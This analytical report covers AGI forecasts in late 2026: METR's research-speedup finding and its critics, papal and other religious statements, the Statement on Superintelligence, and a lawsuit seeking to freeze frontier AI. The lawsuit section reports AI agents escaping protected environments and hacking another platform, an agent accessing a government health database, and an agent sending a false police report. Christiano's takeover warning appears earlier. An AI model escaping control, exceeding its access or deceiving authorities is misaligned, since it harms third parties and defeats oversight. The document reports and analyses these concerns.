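If such gains compound, superintelligence could be close. Suppose Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, and its pace then doubles after every two years' worth. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on. All these later steps together would take less than a year, however many there were. Cotra's naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The numbers in the example are invented, and each step could instead take longer than the last if ideas became harder to find faster than AI improved.

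### The AI Futures Project's revision

In August the AI Futures Project had said in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines hadn't changed much. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right, that speedup also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Other parts of the scenario were behind schedule. In July the AI Futures Project had found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 75% of the expected pace.

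Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprising result by filtering their model's simulations. They kept the same range of inputs, discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's speedup, and looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulations from Kokotajlo's August version would have reached a speedup of 1.7 in time.

They also tried several simpler methods:

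| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

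A simple model by Tom Davidson forecasts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain runaway progress. That timeline would also put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

The filtered simulations give the earliest date because they include the further speedup from automation, which most of the simpler methods leave out, and because they tend to assume that AI is already good at research. In the typical simulation that passed the filter, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that passed the first filter.

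Filtering treats METR's estimate as if it were certain. Suppose someone fully trusts the August model and gives a 4% chance to a real speedup of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that a study like METR's would report such a speedup half the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real is then

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.17

or 17%. To get a much higher figure, a forecaster has to trust the study more or the old model less. Lifland and colleagues seem to have done some of both. They accept that the model was wrong and look for reasons, but reach no firm conclusion. A model that needs its rarest simulations to match the present is a doubtful guide to the next year, so the simpler extrapolations deserve at least as much weight as the February date. They aren't independent confirmation, though, because several of them use data from the same company.

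All the authors now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They assume in both of their current forecasts that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

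### Whether compute for experiments explains the speedup

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. He thinks it would be strange if Anthropic hadn't increased this compute faster than before, because a company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

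His calculations use a model of Greenblatt's, in which

algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, algorithms improve 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress, then overall progress is 1.24 times as fast (Tadepalli's figure) without any help from AI.

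The extra compute also means that less help from AI is needed to explain the speedup. With the same two-thirds share, and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, researchers would have to work about 4.7 times as fast to produce an overall speedup of 1.9 without extra compute. With twice the experiment compute, they would have to work only 2.7 times as fast.

In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once R&D compute is included. For example, dividing METR's 80% between labor and compute in the ratio 55 to 45 leaves 44% for labor.

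This is probably the best objection to the 1.7-fold figure, but it is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than a measurement of what the company did. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, AI would also be partly responsible for that compute. Forecasters should still separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra compute, because AI might keep improving at a rising pace, while a company that keeps increasing its compute faster than before will eventually run short of chips or money.

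### How much faster researchers really work

The high estimates of uplift depend partly on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. The figure of 12 comes from polls in which employees used emoji reactions on Slack to report how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

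Tadepalli tests these claims by asking what staff would give up to keep their AI. His earlier explainer used an uplift of 7, enough to explain an overall speedup of about 1.6, but he now finds that this figure has absurd implications. If a team's output grows only with the square root of its size, working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. In Greenblatt's formula, the same uplift multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9, so Anthropic should also be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute to keep those models. Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would reject both trades.

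OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Losing 40% of the staff cancels out an uplift of 1 / √0.6, or 1.29, and losing 30% of the compute cancels out an uplift of 1.34. An uplift of about 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's question leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may get less from its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger than 10% to 12%.

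Records of finished work avoid the problems of self-reporting but have problems of their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The public evidence therefore supports an uplift well above 1.3 at Anthropic but does not come close to proving an uplift of 10.

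### Progress at other companies

If AI were already the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. Tadepalli had expected this and had stopped considering Google DeepMind a serious competitor. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. He takes this as evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive. The evidence is modest because DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

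Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon has lagged behind METR's trend. This also counts against runaway self-improvement, in which AI's ability to do the companies' own work should grow faster and faster. His readers replied that Anthropic may be far ahead, which matters because METR studied only Anthropic. Four months of data from OpenAI can't refute METR's finding, but they make it risky to assume that the whole industry has sped up as much.

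### From automated AI research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's most basic objection is to the AI Futures Project's assumption that AI that can do AI research would soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field. This objection would apply even if METR were right about everything, because METR measured progress towards AI that can do AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often dispute the same assumption, arguing that AI would still need data from other fields and that collecting it takes time.

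The disagreement is about whether skill at AI research can substitute for experience elsewhere. A Superhuman AI Researcher could run thousands of experiments on training methods and check the results by computer. To become better than the best surgeons or diplomats, AI might have to learn from cases that unfold over months and have no agreed score. But a much better researcher might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. METR's study provides no evidence on either possibility, so it gives no reason to revise a forecast that this step will take decades.

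The AI Futures Project thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but some of its members give Top-Expert-Dominating AI only about a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of that year.

### The range of forecasts in November 2026

Many people revised their timelines after METR's report, but they weren't all forecasting the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes four dates: when AI gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, and when AI has visibly taken over.

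| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | unlikely in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | possible within 6 to 12 months |
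| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is forecasting when humans might lose control of AI rather than when AI will reach a given capability. In lectures in Toronto that month, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. According to Mowshowitz, he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe.

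Patel previously thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for his new date, so his change of mind is not just another reaction to METR's graph.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave his forecasts in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. His 20% is roughly comparable to the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%, because both concern AI that outperforms human experts. Erdil's probability is lower even though it allows an extra year. However, his median of 2040 is for full automation, a later and more demanding event, so comparing it with 2027 would exaggerate the disagreement.

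Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher had appeared by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. He considers a plan bad if it depends on superintelligence not arriving by the end of 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence arrives later.

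## Pope Leo's encyclical and religious responses to AGI predictions

Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical about AI, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), in May 2026, shortly after some forecasters had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. The encyclical never mentions AGI by name. Leo based his argument on harms that AI already causes and on what he thinks people owe one another.

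The letter is an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of document a pope can write. Popes first used encyclicals to instruct bishops, but modern popes often address them to everyone, as Leo did here. Catholic doctrine does not normally treat an encyclical as infallible, or guaranteed free of error, but the Church expects Catholics to take it seriously.

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May and released it on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to industrial capitalism and the conditions of factory workers. It began modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's principles on matters such as wages, property and poverty. Leo XIV applies the same principles to AI.

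### What Leo asks for

Leo does not treat technology as an enemy of humanity, but he argues that AI takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, so it is not neutral. He demands that AI be "disarmed". John Clark Levin explains in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical* that Leo wants AI kept out of war and also wants companies and countries to stop treating its development as an arms race. Leo says that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

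Several of Pope Leo's economic proposals follow from an older Catholic idea that the earth's goods are meant for all people, even when individuals own them. Leo extends this idea to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data. He supports private enterprise but doesn't want a handful of companies to decide alone how the world governs data and algorithms. He also wants GDP to stop being the main measure of prosperity. He recommends retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and mentions new forms of taxation.

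Leo says less about where AI is heading. He criticises the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" and asks decision-makers to consider future generations. He also says that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so they don't fully understand how the systems work or what the systems can do. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those that say AGI is far away. Leo says AI is not conscious today, but Levin notes that he avoids ruling out suffering in future systems.

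### What the Vatican wrote about AGI in 2025

The Vatican had discussed AGI openly 16 months earlier in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), written by two of its departments, one responsible for Catholic doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved the text. *Antiqua et Nova* defines AGI as a single system that can work in every cognitive domain and perform "any task within the scope of human intelligence". It reports that many researchers hope to build AGI, that some expect it to lead to superintelligence or much longer lives, and that others fear it could "eclipse the human person". It calls AGI "hypothetical" and gives no date or probability for its arrival.

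Their main claim about AGI does not depend on when it arrives. They argue that engineers judge a machine's intelligence by whether it produces the right responses, regardless of how, while human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and the search for truth. In a footnote, they add that even if a future AGI system appeared truly intelligent, its intelligence would "remain functional in nature".

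No benchmark score could refute that, because it is a claim about what intelligence is. It also doesn't conflict with the forecasts. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute define their milestones by the work a machine can do, so an AI could meet either definition and still not think in the Vatican's sense. Anyone who cites the Vatican's view as a reason to expect AGI late has therefore confused two questions. (The departments do make a few claims that new systems could overturn. They write, for example, that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".)

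*Antiqua et Nova* also discusses the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The departments write that this danger "demands serious attention", but they consider it more urgent to stop people with bad intentions from misusing AI. They reason that AI's future abilities are unpredictable, while what people do with power is known from history.

The history of human cruelty offers little evidence about whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are, even though it is better documented than the future of AI. Putting the nearer danger first is also harder if the two dangers are close together in time. In January 2025 many forecasters would have put decades between them. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

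### The dispute over what Leo left out

*What the Pope got wrong* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, praises Leo on autonomous weapons and surveillance but calls the encyclical "woefully dated". The article says that much of the encyclical, such as its attention to biased algorithms and water use, could have come from a 2022 AI ethics paper. Leo doesn't discuss AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. The article also criticises retraining as a remedy for unemployment, because it suits small-scale job losses and would do little if AI companies automated as much work as they hope to. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at the launch, was clearer than the Pope about the need to redistribute wealth worldwide.

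Levin was surprised by the same gap but judged the encyclical much more kindly. He thinks Leo wrote about today's technology and meant to begin a conversation, and he hopes for another encyclical on the new moral questions before AGI arrives. He also reads the call to disarm AI as direct support for international work on AGI safety. The encyclical never names AGI, so it doesn't directly support that reading, though a race to build AGI would clearly be one of the races Leo condemns.

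Some evidence supports Levin's reading. The day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The Vatican clearly plans to keep working on AI. But it would need such a commission for chatbots and autonomous weapons too, so the commission doesn't show that anyone there is preparing a teaching on AGI.

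Both critics think the Vatican did better in 2025, and they are right that its departments mentioned AGI that year. But the departments' text treated AGI as one speculative possibility and ranked its dangers below ordinary misuse. The magazine Commonweal describes the text as an attempt to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AI, which seems closer to its wording than the critics' reading. An encyclical that repeated those passages would probably have disappointed Transformer too.

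Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, gave a stronger warning. He wrote in Transformer that superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". He also signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. His condition does not depend on a forecast, since it applies whether a company is two years from superintelligence or 30. It would allow development to continue if someone judged the oversight sufficient.

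Levin's criticism rests on his claim that scientists expect AGI in two to ten years, which from May 2026 means between 2028 and 2036. The Metaculus median of 2033 falls in that range. The AI Impacts survey gives a later date, 2047, for high-level machine intelligence, and the LEAP experts' median is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. If Leo had asked scientists for a date, the answer would have depended on which ones he asked and how they defined AGI.

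### Why a moral teaching might avoid a date

Catholics still read *Rerum novarum* after 135 years, and Leo presumably hopes his own encyclical will be read for as long, but a prediction in it could prove wrong within five years. Naming a year would also invite headlines like those about AI 2027, and later popes would have to explain the prediction.

A date for AGI would also make the encyclical's conclusions easier to reject. If Leo had written that governments must not use AI for mass surveillance because AGI will arrive by 2030, someone who expected AGI in 2070 could dismiss the rule along with the forecast. But governments can already use AI to watch their citizens, and the objection to this is just as strong if AGI never comes.

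The Church claims authority in faith and morals, but it has no special knowledge of how fast algorithms improve. A pope who chose between the Metaculus and AI Impacts dates for AGI would be guessing like everyone else, and Catholics might mistake his guess for Church teaching.

Leo's account of human dignity also holds up well without a forecast. He writes that dignity "does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position in life", because God gives it to everyone. If he is right, people would keep all their worth even if machines became better than them at everything. Transformer wanted Leo to consider the writer Dean Ball's question of what people should do once they are no longer the cleverest beings on the planet. Leo's principle partly answers this by establishing what people would still be worth, but it offers little guidance on how they should spend their days or who should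 be in charge.

### What the silence costs

The value of some of Leo's practical advice depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose a translator loses her job and spends three years retraining as a bookkeeper. She gets 17 years of work if AI takes over bookkeeping 20 years from now, but only two if that happens in five years. Retraining is good advice in the first case but nearly useless in the second, when she would need an income that doesn't depend on finding another job. Levin agrees with Transformer here. He expects AI to transform the economy deeply, and thinks Leo's remedies will not be enough if it does.

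Governments also need some idea of when AGI might arrive to decide when to start preparing. If countries began negotiating a treaty in 2026 and took seven years to bring it into force, the Metaculus median implies about an even chance that AGI would arrive first. Even if a sceptic halved that probability, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the treaty came too late, which is reason enough to begin. This calculation needs only a rough probability, so nobody has to believe in a particular year.

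*Antiqua et Nova* recommends that governments, companies and families respond to AI's uses as their effects on society become clearer. This advice suits a technology like social media, whose harms emerged over a decade or more. It would work badly if AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a year, as in the AI 2027 scenario, because the effects might not become clear until it was too late to respond.

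Leo could have discussed AGI without giving a date by writing that *if* companies become able to build machines more capable than people, they must meet certain conditions before doing so. One response to Transformer's article suggests a possible condition, that no company should release a leading AI model before it has been independently evaluated. Its writer suspects that the head of an AI company would much prefer a lecture about water use to such a requirement. The two departments had already used conditional reasoning in their footnote, where they considered what would be true of a future AGI without predicting one.

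Another response defends Leo's caution on the grounds that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that exaggerated-sounding warnings might do more harm than good. That is a fair objection to a pope announcing that AGI is coming, but it has much less force against a conditional warning, which doesn't become false if progress slows. These are strong reasons not to give a date, but they don't really explain why Leo didn't discuss AGI.

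### Evangelical statements

A group of American evangelicals had been more direct in May 2025, when the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter about AI. They wrote that the world was approaching AGI. They favoured the rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

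The pastors' request implies a forecast, although without a date. It makes sense only if AGI is possible and close enough for a sitting president to affect, but it doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2038. The pastors also distinguished more clearly between the AI they wanted and the AI they feared than Leo does in his broader criticism of the AI race. That distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since companies hope to cure diseases with the same general systems they are trying to make more autonomous.

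Southern Baptists had made a different kind of prediction in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), organised by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Its signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities in ways nobody could yet imagine, but denied that it would ever have the same worth as a human being or satisfy the human longing for a perfect world. Their first prediction is already partly true. Their denial, like the Vatican's footnote, is about the status of machines, and no measurement of what AI can do would settle it.

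### Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist responses

Few religious statements outside Christianity rely on AGI forecasts. No major Jewish, Muslim or Buddhist authority seems to have published a teaching that depends on when AGI will arrive.

Leaders of all three religions have endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short declaration that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and representatives of Buddhism and other religions signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Its principles are that AI should be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. These principles apply to a program that screens job applications as much as to AGI, and the signatories made no prediction about how capable AI will become.

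Soryu Forall, a Buddhist teacher who founded a monastic community in Vermont, has gone further, warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The journalist Annie Lowrey described his attempts to bring Buddhist ethics to people who work on AI in *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending* (2023). His warning depends on AI becoming extremely powerful, but he speaks for his own community, not for Buddhism as a whole.

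Jewish writers often discuss AI through the legend of the golem, a figure that a rabbi makes from clay and brings to life. In some versions, the rabbi loses control of it. The legend raises questions about responsibility that a forecast of AGI would make more urgent. Muslim scholars have mostly written about present uses of AI, such as whether a program may answer questions of religious law.

Judaism, Islam and Buddhism have no equivalent of a pope who can publish one teaching for all their followers, so an absence of official statements is only weak evidence that believers consider AGI distant or unimportant.

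### AGI as an apocalypse

Some scholars of religion have asked whether AGI predictions are themselves religious. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares popular books by technologists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected a perfect new one to replace it, and believed that the faithful would live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in the books of the technologists, who see the human body as a limitation, expect intelligent machines to transform the world, and hope that people will escape death by copying their minds into computers.

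Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, did fieldwork among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and among people preoccupied with superintelligence. In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), she describes how expectations about AI give some people hope in the present and lead others to despair.

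The Vatican makes a similar comparison, but as a moral criticism. The two departments warned in 2025 that people who look to AI for meaning risk creating a substitute for God, which Scripture condemns as idolatry. In March 2026, two months before the encyclical, the International Theological Commission published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a study of transhumanism and related ideas. Mares (2026) reports that it warns of a "virtual God" in a "world ruled by machines". Neither warning depends on AGI being possible, because people can put too much trust in a machine that is much less capable than they imagine.

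Geraci's pattern of a corrupt world followed by salvation fits a book that promises digital immortality far better than it fits a survey of AI researchers or a chart of METR's time horizons, which contain neither element. AI 2027 fits the pattern in part. Its events accelerate towards a final crisis, but nobody is saved in its "race" ending.

The comparison may help explain how the public receives a forecast. People who know stories about the end of the world can easily hear "AGI in 2027" as a prophecy with a deadline, even if the forecaster meant the most likely year in a wide distribution. It might also help explain why AI 2027 attracted so many readers.

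A forecast's resemblance to religious apocalypse can't show whether the forecast is true. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world government. The plot fits the apocalyptic pattern that Geraci describes, in which destruction is followed by a new world. Atomic bombs existed by 1945, though no world government has formed, so a critic who had dismissed the whole novel as religion in disguise would have been wrong about the bombs.

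A short calculation shows how little the resemblance proves. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. The reader also thinks people would be telling apocalyptic stories about AI with 90% probability if that were true and 80% if it weren't, since people have told such stories about many things. Learning that the stories exist changes the reader's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.325

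or about 33%. The numbers are invented, but whenever the two probabilities are close, the stories are almost worthless as evidence in either direction. The reader learns much more from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

The comparison is more useful when it draws attention to the habit of reinterpreting failed predictions, which would make forecasts unreliable. The American preacher William Miller persuaded many thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. When the last predicted date passed, some of his followers decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check it. AGI forecasters could do something similar, because AGI has so many definitions that a forecaster whose date has passed can often find one that AI already meets. The Forecasting Research Institute's fixed definition and panel vote make this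 harder.

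## The Statement on Superintelligence and civil-society disputes over AGI predictions

Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence have also mostly avoided giving a date for it. Their best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

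In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories did not pause. The ban proposed in its 2025 statement, unlike the pause, has no fixed length.

The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Religious leaders such as Paolo Benanti also signed, for reasons related more to oversight than to timing.

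The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the statement's first day, and the total soon passed 50,000. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters, last updated in March 2026 or later, shows 134,015, which is probably the more recent count.

The Institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64% of respondents agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap that wide.

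### What depends on superintelligence being near

The statement mentions timing only in its introduction, which says that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". This claim is about the companies' goals, so a signatory can accept it while expecting the companies to fail.

The ban makes sense however far away superintelligence is. If it is 40 years away, governments would be forbidding something nobody can do yet. Mowshowitz uses this point against the statement's loudest critics, most of whom don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a sensibly written ban would hardly affect AI development during those years. This is a good reply to people who fear an immediate loss of useful products, but not to those who fear a badly written law or the surveillance needed to enforce it.

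The dangers the statement lists, including mass unemployment, loss of freedom and human extinction, could follow whenever superintelligence is built, but the case for acting now depends on how soon that might be. If companies won't be ready to build it for 40 years, scientists might agree on a safe method first, and the ban would never stop anyone. They almost certainly wouldn't agree within two years, so on that timeline the ban would have to stop some of the richest companies in the world.

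Enforcing the ban would also require forecasts, even though the statement itself doesn't include one. Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. On that reading, a regulator would have to estimate that chance for each training run. Suppose the regulator blocks any run with more than a 1% chance, and companies start ten very large, equally risky runs a year. If the overall chance of superintelligence that year is 20%, each run has about a 2.2% chance and the regulator blocks them all. If the overall chance is 0.5%, each run has about a 0.05% chance and the regulator allows them all.

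A petition from autumn 2026, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, relies instead on the speed of AI progress. In it, a group of online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers calls for a global slowdown because "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it". This argument would fail if safety research caught up, even if superintelligence were close. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the claim about AI's speed, but there is no comparable measurement of how fast people are getting better at controlling it.

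### Yudkowsky and Soares on timing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much broader halt. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. They propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

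In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive. They consider the outcome of building it easy to predict and its date hard to predict, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but nobody can predict where each molecule will end up.

Yudkowsky had explained his distrust of dates in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay points out that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These examples show that even the people doing the work can be badly surprised, but they are hand-picked, and the many failed early predictions of AGI show that experts can also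 expect a technology too soon. Despite his distrust of dates, Yudkowsky has argued that Cotra's median of 2050 was too late.

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal still depends on timing, even though it gives no date. Monitoring the world's chips would be costly, and it would be hard to justify in 2026 if superintelligence were certain to be 50 years away. But their case needs only a modest chance that it is close, and the surer someone is that superintelligence would be fatal, the smaller that chance can be. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 2% a year, or 10% over five years. If superintelligence followed AGI at once, someone who shared Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the outcome would put the risk of human extinction from waiting five years at nearly 10%. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of disaster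 would put the risk at about 2.5%.

### The lawsuit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze development of the most advanced AI. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI independently carry out or direct research into more capable systems.

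The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. A practice can be unlawful under it because it breaks some other law, such as one against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
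- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources responding to the practice it is challenging. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with threats from AI. They probably make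 this claim to meet the requirement.

Their most unusual evidence is the companies' own statements. The table lists some of the warnings quoted in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

| Source | Year | Warning | Date given for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive | 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | none |
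| Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive | 2023 | AI could cause "civilization destruction" | none |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | AGI could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity" | plausibly by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | none |
| Anthropic's share-sale documents | 2026 | insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe | none |

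Only one of these warnings includes a year, and it is qualified with "plausibly", which makes it a much weaker claim than a median forecast. The plaintiffs add urgency by writing that the companies also say they are rapidly approaching the point where AI improves itself without human help.

The warnings make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't know about the danger, but the warnings are weak evidence of how large it is. Altman's remark is 11 years old, and Amodei's 25% is one person's guess. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of.

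The evidence about existing systems is more concrete. The plaintiffs write that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The plaintiffs also cite an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

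A judge could rule on the hacking without taking a view on when AGI will arrive. A freeze on all more capable models is harder to justify without one, because most of the harm it is meant to prevent lies in the future. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but expects the plaintiffs to struggle to get the freeze. He argues that they equate incomplete understanding of AI with a lack of control, although engineers and doctors manage the risks of aircraft and medicines they can't fully predict. That comparison works best for failures that stay small enough to learn from, and the plaintiffs are most worried about a failure too large for that.

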